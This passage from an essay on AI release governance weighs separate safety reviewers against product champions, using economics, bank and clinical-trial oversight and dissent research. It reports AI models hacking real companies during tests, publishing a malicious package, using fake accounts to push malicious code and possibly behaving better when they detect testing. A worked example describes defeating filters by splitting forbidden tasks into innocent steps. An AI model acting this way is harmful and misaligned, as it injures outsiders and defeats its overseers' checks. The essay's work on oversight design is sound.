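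This weakens any argument for separate review that relies on Rogers, but has little effect on one that relies on Royer. Essilor, Lafarge and RCA were all producers deciding whether to launch their own products, and most participants in the valve experiment believed in a product that their imaginary company would sell.

An organisation that adopts an innovation can run a trial and refuse it, which is a check on the seller's enthusiasm. Business customers can do the same with a model, but the model can also help a criminal break into the computer of someone who was never a customer. A separate reviewer at the company producing the model therefore also has to consider people who had no chance to refuse it.

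### Losses that fall on outsiders

Essilor's lens cost the company a lot of money but did little harm to anyone else, and poor sales slowly corrected the mistake. A dangerous model, however, may sell very well. In the valve experiment, the bad news was about sales, so participants who dropped the valve were helping their company. An AI developer can get excellent news about sales while getting bad news about safety, in which case dropping the model may help everyone except the company.

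Suppose a release is worth 100 to the company and has a 2 percent chance of causing 10,000 in harm, of which the company would bear 5 percent, or 500. The company's expected loss is 10, so it expects to come out 90 ahead. Society's expected loss is 200, twice what the release is worth to the company.

An unbiased decision-maker acting for the company would still release this model. The company's expected loss reaches 100 only when the chance of harm is 20 percent, whereas society's reaches 100 at 1 percent. If a champion put the chance at 0.5 percent and a separate reviewer corrected it to 2 percent, the decision would stay the same, because the problem lies in the company's incentives, which a better estimate doesn't change.

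The same incentives affect safeguards. A filter that cost 20 and halved the chance of harm would save society 100 but the company only 5, so the company wouldn't buy it.

Whether a release is worthwhile also depends on its benefits to users. If users gained 150 more than they paid, the release would be worth 250 in total against an expected loss of 200, and a reviewer who considered only the harm would be wrong to stop it. The company can also be too cautious. If it earned only 5 from a model that gave users another 300, it would hold the model back to avoid its own expected loss of 10, although society would gain 105 from the release.

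Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicted that AI companies would invest too little in preventing such harms. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms deciding how much AI to deploy. In the model, the social damage from security breaches is (1 + *e*)*pL*, where *p* is the chance of a breach, *L* is the firm's own loss, and *e* is the outside loss as a multiple of *L*. In the example above, *e* is 19. When *e* is above zero, firms in the model deploy at least as much AI as is best for society, and often more.

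The 5 percent is an invented figure, and the real share probably varies widely. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI delayed expensive research and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That incident was visible and had an identifiable culprit, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a released model helps someone hack a hospital, the victims bear most of the cost, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out for cyberattacks generally.

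Making developers pay for more of the harm would be a more direct remedy than changing who reviews the model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons from nuclear power, collects arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. The company in the example would still want to release unless it had to pay for at least half the harm. But if its assets were 2,000, it could pay for at most a fifth, and its expected loss would be only 40.

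*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a developer that sells its model to other firms, which build products on it and invest in making those products safe. Making the developer liable for accidents can raise or lower the firms' investment in safety, depending on their costs.

All this weakens the case for a separate reviewer whose job is to give the company an unbiased opinion, but strengthens it for a reviewer with different instructions, such as OpenAI's board committee, which must set aside shareholders' interests. It also favours reviewers outside the company, provided they count benefits to users as well as harm.

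### Competition without a champion

A company may release a model because its rivals have released theirs, even if nobody there much believes in it. In September 2026, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* reported that Google's flagship model, which its chief executive had promised for June, still hadn't appeared. Meta's chief AI officer publicly mocked Google that week by asking "gemini who?" The continued delay shows that such pressure doesn't always force a release, but replacing a champion would not remove the pressure.

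*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how competition could lead to a dangerous release even if everyone judged the danger correctly. Two developers are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The prize is worth *V*. The follower gets a share *S* of it and the leader gets the rest. The system is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both developers suffer a loss *D*. Deploying costs *I*. A developer that is deciding whether to lead or follow compares

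(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* with *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected cost of ruin is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it cancels out. Leading becomes worthwhile once *V* reaches *I* / (π(1 − 2*S*)). If the follower gets 20 percent of the prize, the system is 90 percent likely to be safe and deployment costs 54, each developer will want to deploy first once the prize is worth 100, whether ruin would cost it a thousand or a million.

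The paper's remedy is a penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys. If the leader had to pay a deposit of 540, refunded only if the system proved safe, no one would want to lead unless the prize were worth at least 200.

The risk of ruin cancels out of the decision only if holding back a model doesn't make ruin less likely, because a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. That may be roughly right for a race towards a single catastrophe, but it is wrong for most of the harm that models have done so far, because that harm adds up across models. A developer that holds back a model prevents the harm that model would have done, even if a rival's model does harm of its own.

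Competition can also influence the reviewers. Safety staff may believe that the world is better off if their own careful company stays ahead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. Someone who believes this could have no attachment to a particular model and judge its faults accurately, but still recommend releasing it. A reviewer from another department may well share this belief, since it is a reason to join the company. Separate review inside the company is therefore a weak remedy for competitive pressure, and an outside reviewer with authority over all the rivals would be a better one.

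### Harm before release

Essilor could test its lens for years without hurting anyone, but in 2026, models from several developers harmed outsiders during pre-release tests.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was misconfigured and left it connected. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes. The package was available for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

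Other developers had similar accidents. In August, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported a break-in that also resulted from a configuration error. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported that in May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, partly by guessing passwords, during a test that the evaluation firm Irregular ran.

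A review at release would have come too late for all of these, and in OpenAI's case it might never have happened. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the more capable of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The break-in also happened under conditions customers would not have met. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended all the safeguards on its released products to internal tests. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in place, which is the setup a launch reviewer would have examined.

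Timing therefore favours reviewers who work with a model from early on, whoever they report to.

Testing caused the harm, which is a more awkward problem. To find out what a model can do, testers remove some of its safeguards, and using outside testers doesn't make this safe. An outside partner supplied Anthropic's exercises, and Irregular supplied Google's. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how, during a test by the UK's AISI, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. More review means more of this kind of testing, so someone also has to review the tests.

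### Withdrawing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. It can also watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, surveillance and fraud. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't change, withdraw or monitor the copies that other people run.

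In the earlier example, suppose the company could withdraw a hosted model quickly enough to prevent three-quarters of the harm. Society's expected loss would fall from 200 to 50, which is less than the release is worth to the company. If the company published the weights instead, the expected loss would stay at 200. The same test results could therefore justify hosting a model but not publishing it. A separate reviewer matters more for publication because nobody can correct the mistake later.

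Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done, and the option to withdraw helps only if someone is willing to use it. The research on escalation applies best to AI at this point, because a company deciding whether to withdraw a popular model has already committed itself and then had bad news. The people who launched the model are the most likely to explain that news away, so the experiments support having a separate decision-maker after release at least as much as before it. The ease of withdrawal weakens the case for a long review before launch, but only if someone outside the release team can order the withdrawal.

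### Many releases in a short time

Essilor's managers had a decade to become attached to one lens. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, it would release about seven models in the three months that the outside reviewers spent on its safety case for one.

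People have less time to grow attached to a model that will be obsolete in a month, which slightly weakens the argument from conviction. They may instead become attached to the whole series or to the release schedule. Frequent releases also leave less time for new reviewers, who have to learn about each model before judging it. Rotating loan officers worked in Argentina, but those rotations happened only every three years.

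One solution is to review only what has changed since the last model, because a full review of every release could be wasteful. Neon, for example, scored just one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. But small changes accumulate. If each of ten releases were 10 percent riskier than the one before, the last would be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started from, although no single comparison would look alarming. A release team used to comparing each model with the previous one could easily miss this. A separate reviewer who compares each new model with the last fully reviewed one would be more likely to notice.

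One advantage of frequent releases is that reviewers get more feedback. A reviewer who sees twenty models a year can at least begin to count how many turn out to be safe. However, disasters are rare, so the count will include few of them, and many small updates to one model don't provide much independent evidence.

### Faults that a neutral reviewer would also miss

The executives in the 1997 experiments had the information they needed to make the right choice. AI reviewers often have nothing comparable.

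Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some early exercises meant to teach the model appropriate limits, such as giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these out of the second version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the gap was no larger than those Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company chose it.

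Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. When Anthropic later simulated the misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in about a third of theirs. Before the release, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

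Separate review might not have helped here, even though the employees who preferred the second version were in effect its first customers. A neutral reviewer would have seen the same small difference in the test results and might reasonably have called it noise. A rule to choose the safer-looking version whenever the tests are inconclusive would have worked better, and the release team could have followed that rule itself.

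More access doesn't always settle such questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) solely on the company's own report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR saw extensive private data for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but still wrote that much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

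METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. AISI and Anthropic likewise agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behave better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may notice that they are being tested.

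Uncertainty of this kind limits what any reviewer can achieve, but it also makes the choice of reviewer more important. An enthusiast and a sceptic will find it hard to disagree for long about a clear test result, but when the result is unclear, they will rely on what they already believed, as happened at Essilor.

### What survives of the comparison

The findings from champion research that carry over best concern how committed people read ambiguous evidence, which AI developers have plenty of. How much their bias matters depends on how dangerous the model is. In the worked example, the release is bad for the company only if the true chance of harm is above 20 percent, so correcting a champion's optimism changes the company's decision only in that range. There, a separate reviewer who judges the risk accurately could save the company from a disaster that its own staff had convinced themselves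 not to expect. Between 1 and 20 percent, leaving aside the benefits to users, the release is bad for society but good for the company, and a reviewer who serves the company will approve it even after judging the risk accurately.

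## What a working separation would need

An accurate judgement of a model's risk is useful only if the company has to act on it. NASA's safety staff and Boeing's certifiers were independent on paper but not in practice, so the details of an arrangement matter more than whether it is called independent. Company auditors, banks and the people who run clinical trials have worked on such details for decades, and an AI developer could borrow from all of them.

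### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first is the staff who make and sell the product and must manage its risks. The second helps them manage those risks, and also monitors and challenges them. The third, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

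In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford describes how an AI company could divide responsibility for managing risk. Research and product managers would form the first line, and risk managers and lawyers the second. Internal auditors, the third line, would give the board information that didn't come from the executives. Under this scheme, deployment review fits best in the second line, and the auditors check whether it works.

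The scheme has well-known weaknesses. Second-line staff may work so closely with profit-seekers that they adopt the same attitude to risk. They often lack the skill to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own, but much of it concerns fraud and financial controls, and one study relied on managers' impressions of whether risk had fallen.

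The argument for auditors at AI companies rests mostly on incentives. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a pause is so expensive that the people applying a safety framework have strong reasons to decide that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend meetings and read documents to see whether staff were treating the framework as a formality. They could also take confidential reports from employees who feared dismissal for talking to outsiders. But senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

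The EU's code of practice already requires developers that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that auditors could do this by examining release decisions, warnings and overrides as well as the models. These process checks stay useful longer than model tests, which go out of date as people find new ways to attack a model.

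### Effective challenge in banks

American banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, whether borrowers will repay. Since 2011, regulators have wanted these models to face "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. Under the original guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

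The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. Under the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a challenger needs expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about change. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had the expertise but lacked the standing.

The new text also says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* interprets this as less emphasis on strict organisational independence, which supporters of embedded review might welcome. But the regulators still warn about conflicting incentives between the people who build a model and those who check it. They base the revision on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and these are weaker evidence than the loan records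 from Argentina.

For an AI developer, the guidance is only an analogy. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance excludes generative AI and that supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

Doctors who run a drug trial can become as attached to the drug as a release team is to its model. In 1967 an expert group advising the US National Institutes of Health concluded that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. It recommended that a formal committee watch the results as they came in. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how such committees should work, but it is still a draft, so *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) remains FDA's final guidance.

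While a trial is running, the committee and its statisticians are often the only people who can compare patients on the new drug with the rest. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor (usually the company developing the drug) or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. A written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient enrols, sets out when the committee will meet, what it will see and what would justify stopping the trial early.

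The FDA usually considers it appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. But the committee should still see the evidence of benefit, since it can't otherwise judge whether a risk is worth taking.

A very independent committee may know too little about the trial, so many committees split their meetings. In the open session, the sponsor's staff and the trial's doctors share what they know and raise problems. The committee then discusses the comparative results in a closed session without them. An AI developer could do the same. Embedded staff who had watched the model during training would describe anything odd and answer questions, then leave before the reviewers made their decision.

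Some features would be harder to copy. A developer can't hide all the test results from the people who have to fix the model, though reviewers could keep some tests secret so that nobody trains the model to pass them. The committee also can only make recommendations. The sponsor makes the final decision and often appoints the members. However, the FDA can request the committee's records after the trial and wants sponsors to tell it about every safety recommendation, so ignoring one is risky.

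The FDA also doubts that committees are practical for very short trials, and suggests planned pauses, such as one before each increase in dose. A developer that releases a model every few weeks could pause for a full review before any large jump in ability. Between those pauses, a standing committee could follow the whole series of models, as some drug committees follow several related trials.

### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

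If everyone at a release meeting agrees, a manager might appoint someone to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether such a devil's advocate works as well as a person who really holds the opposing view.

Nemeth describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Participants all favoured a low sum, but the messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum out of conviction. In others, that member used the same words, but participants knew they were playing devil's advocate. Participants facing the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those facing the devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

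*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, which used a management problem to compare a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group didn't know the first advocate's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument, and knew that the third believed it. The sincere dissenter prompted more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three. Being asked to argue a position removed the benefit even when the advocate believed it.

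Nemeth's experiments measured the thoughts and ideas people produced, not the quality of their decisions. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. But in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role made it easier for people who already disagreed to keep saying so.

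A developer should therefore look for employees who already doubt a release, as Royer's exit champions doubted their projects, before it assigns anyone to play the doubter. This need not conflict with the rule that keeps people with strong views off trial committees, if the doubter gives evidence in the open session and someone with a more open mind makes the decision.

### The arrangements and their costs

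The table combines these models with the earlier evidence. No company has tested all nine arrangements together.

| Arrangement | Purpose | Drawn from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line and budget outside the release team | Stops release managers from starving the review of money or staff | NASA's technical authority | Duplicate specialists, who hear less of the daily talk |
| Pay and promotion unrelated to release dates | Makes it cheaper to report bad news | Loan officers in Argentina | Reviewers gain little from a good release |
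| Stopping rules that others set before results arrive | Prevents people from moving the limit to fit the result | Trial charters; experiments on executives | A rule may not suit an unfamiliar model |
| Written first judgement before hearing the case for release | Reduces borrowed optimism | The valve experiment; review of DeepMind's safety case | Repeated analysis |
| Direct access to the model and a minimum time | Lets reviewers find what the release team missed | Problems with rushed drug approvals | Later releases; greater risk of leaks |
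| Power to stop a release or send it to the board | Gets an objection to someone with authority | OpenAI's board committee; the 2006 shuttle dispute | Delays to safe models |
| Written reasons when someone overrules a reviewer | Makes overruling harder to hide | Trial committees; bank records of exceptions | Documents that a court might later demand |
| Coverage of internal use | Catches harm before launch | The break-ins of 2026; Gomez and colleagues | Slower research |
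| A record of missed harms and needless delays | Shows whether reviewers are too lenient or too strict | Complaints about nuclear regulators | Years of record-keeping |

The champion still has a job. The release team knows the most about what the model can do for people, so it should write the case for release and answer the reviewers' questions. A written case also makes it easier to tell evidence from confidence, a distinction the Dutch building firms may have missed.

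Reviewers should write down their first judgement before they read the case for release. Working from the raw results, they could estimate the chance of serious harm and name a finding that would change their minds. If they gave only the estimate, they might feel obliged to defend it, and would then be escalating a commitment of their own.

A stopping rule also has to allow for chance. If a safe model faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The rule could allow a repeat test after a single failure, as long as this is specified in advance and reviewers count both results. Newcomers in Liang's experiments were tempted by near misses, so reviewers might also judge better if they form an overall view before learning how close a score came to the limit.

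The minimum review time should start when reviewers receive the version that customers will get, and restart if the release team changes it substantially. Otherwise a developer could give reviewers three weeks with an early version and two days with the one being released.

Reviewers could have the power to hold a release until a board committee has heard both sides, for example within ten days. This would be milder than a permanent veto, which would let reviewers block benefits they never see. The hold should continue if the committee misses its deadline, because otherwise directors could approve a release by failing to meet. The committee would also need its own technical staff.

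Under the bank guidance, banks generally check a model before first using it, but in urgent cases they can start earlier if they explain its limitations and restrict or monitor its use. An AI developer could make a similar exception for internal use, letting a few researchers use a new model on a sealed network before the review is complete. The permission should expire, since an exception without an end date could easily become the usual route.

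Needless delays are hard to record, because a delayed model usually gets extra safeguards and nobody can be sure afterwards whether it needed them. The company could instead score reviewers on smaller predictions, such as whether attackers will get past a particular filter within a month. If a reviewer gives each of a hundred such events a 20 percent chance, about twenty should happen. The reviewer is overestimating the risk if only five happen and underestimating it if forty do.

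### One release under two arrangements

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in nine days. Testers send it 500 dangerous hacking requests, and 14 get past its filters, a rate of 2.8 percent when the company's limit is 2 percent. A filter with a true failure rate of 2 percent would let through 14 or more about 13 percent of the time, so the release team can reasonably argue that the result was bad luck.

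Suppose first that the release team decides. The product manager reviews the 14 failures and concludes that five of the requests were harmless. That leaves nine failures, or 1.8 percent, which is within the limit. A tester on the team has noticed that the model will help with a forbidden task if the user splits it into innocent-looking steps. The manager promises to look into this for the next version. Executives see a slide that lists the filters as meeting the standard, and the model launches on time.

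The manager may have been sincere, and even right about the five requests, but nobody checked whether the 486 blocked requests also included harmless ones. If the same proportion of them, about 36 percent, were harmless, removing those too would return the failure rate to 2.8 percent.

Suppose the company has separated the decision from the release team. The reviewers have had the final model for two weeks. Before reading the case for release, they estimated a 15 percent chance of serious misuse in the first year and wrote that a reliable way around the filters would double it. Months ago, the board's committee approved a stopping rule that defines which requests count as dangerous and settles any doubt against release. Under that rule, the 2.8 percent result blocks a general launch.

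The release team writes its case, including the argument about the five requests. In the open session, the tester, whose pay doesn't depend on the product manager, describes the split-up tasks. The reviewers try 100 of these, and 22 work.

In the closed session, the reviewers accept that the five requests were harmless and agree to correct the next version of the test, checking the blocked requests as well. The split-up tasks worry them more. They recommend launching to 200 vetted customers while engineers improve the filters. The chief executive wants a full launch because a rival is about to release its own model. The hold stays in place for four days while the board's committee hears both sides, and the committee then backs the reviewers in writing. The engineers reduce successful attacks from 22 in 100 to three, and the general launch goes ahead 16 days late.

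The company records the 16-day delay as a drawback for its customers, alongside the fault. In this example, the tester had found a real fault. If none of the split-up tasks had worked, the stopping rule would still have delayed the launch, even though the model might have been safe. A more careful product manager could have found the fault without a separate reviewer, but the company would then have depended on having such a manager.

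### Shares, small developers and reviewers who go wrong

A reviewer who owns $3 million of company shares would lose $60,000 if a delay they recommended cut the share price by 2 percent. Owning shares also gives a reviewer a reason to fear a disaster, but mainly because of what it would cost the company rather than outsiders.

Trial committees would exclude a reviewer who held shares in the company. An AI developer that did the same might lose many of its most knowledgeable reviewers. It could instead pay new reviewers entirely in cash, help existing ones exchange their shares for a broad investment fund, and let people with large holdings give evidence but not vote. This would raise salary costs, and some good candidates would probably refuse the job.

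A company with thirty employees can't support a separate review department, and its founder may be both chief executive and main champion. Gomez and colleagues describe a mixed arrangement in which one senior auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. This would probably suit a small developer better than outsourcing everything, because the auditor would answer to the board, know the systems and control who saw sensitive material. But it would be less independent than outsourcing, particularly if the founder dominated the board.

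The bank regulators expect their guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but recognise that some smaller banks have unusually risky models. AI needs a similar exception, since a small team might release a dangerous model. The amount of review should depend on what the model can do rather than on the size of the company.

Reviewers can also be captured, meaning they side with the people they are supposed to check. Schuett notes that internal auditors in other industries sometimes team up with management. Fixed terms, with only the board able to dismiss a reviewer, would protect reviewers from threats but wouldn't keep them from becoming friends with the people they review. Regular rotation would make such friendships less likely, but each departing reviewer would take some knowledge with them, as departing loan officers did. Staggering the terms would limit the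 loss.

Some reviewers may object to everything. Colleagues soon stop listening to them, as they did to Essilor's sceptical director. A record of each reviewer's predictions would help the company tell well-founded pessimism from habitual objection. But the release team shouldn't be able to request an assessment of a reviewer whenever that reviewer objects, or every objection would put the reviewer's job at risk. The board's committee should assess all reviewers on dates set in advance.
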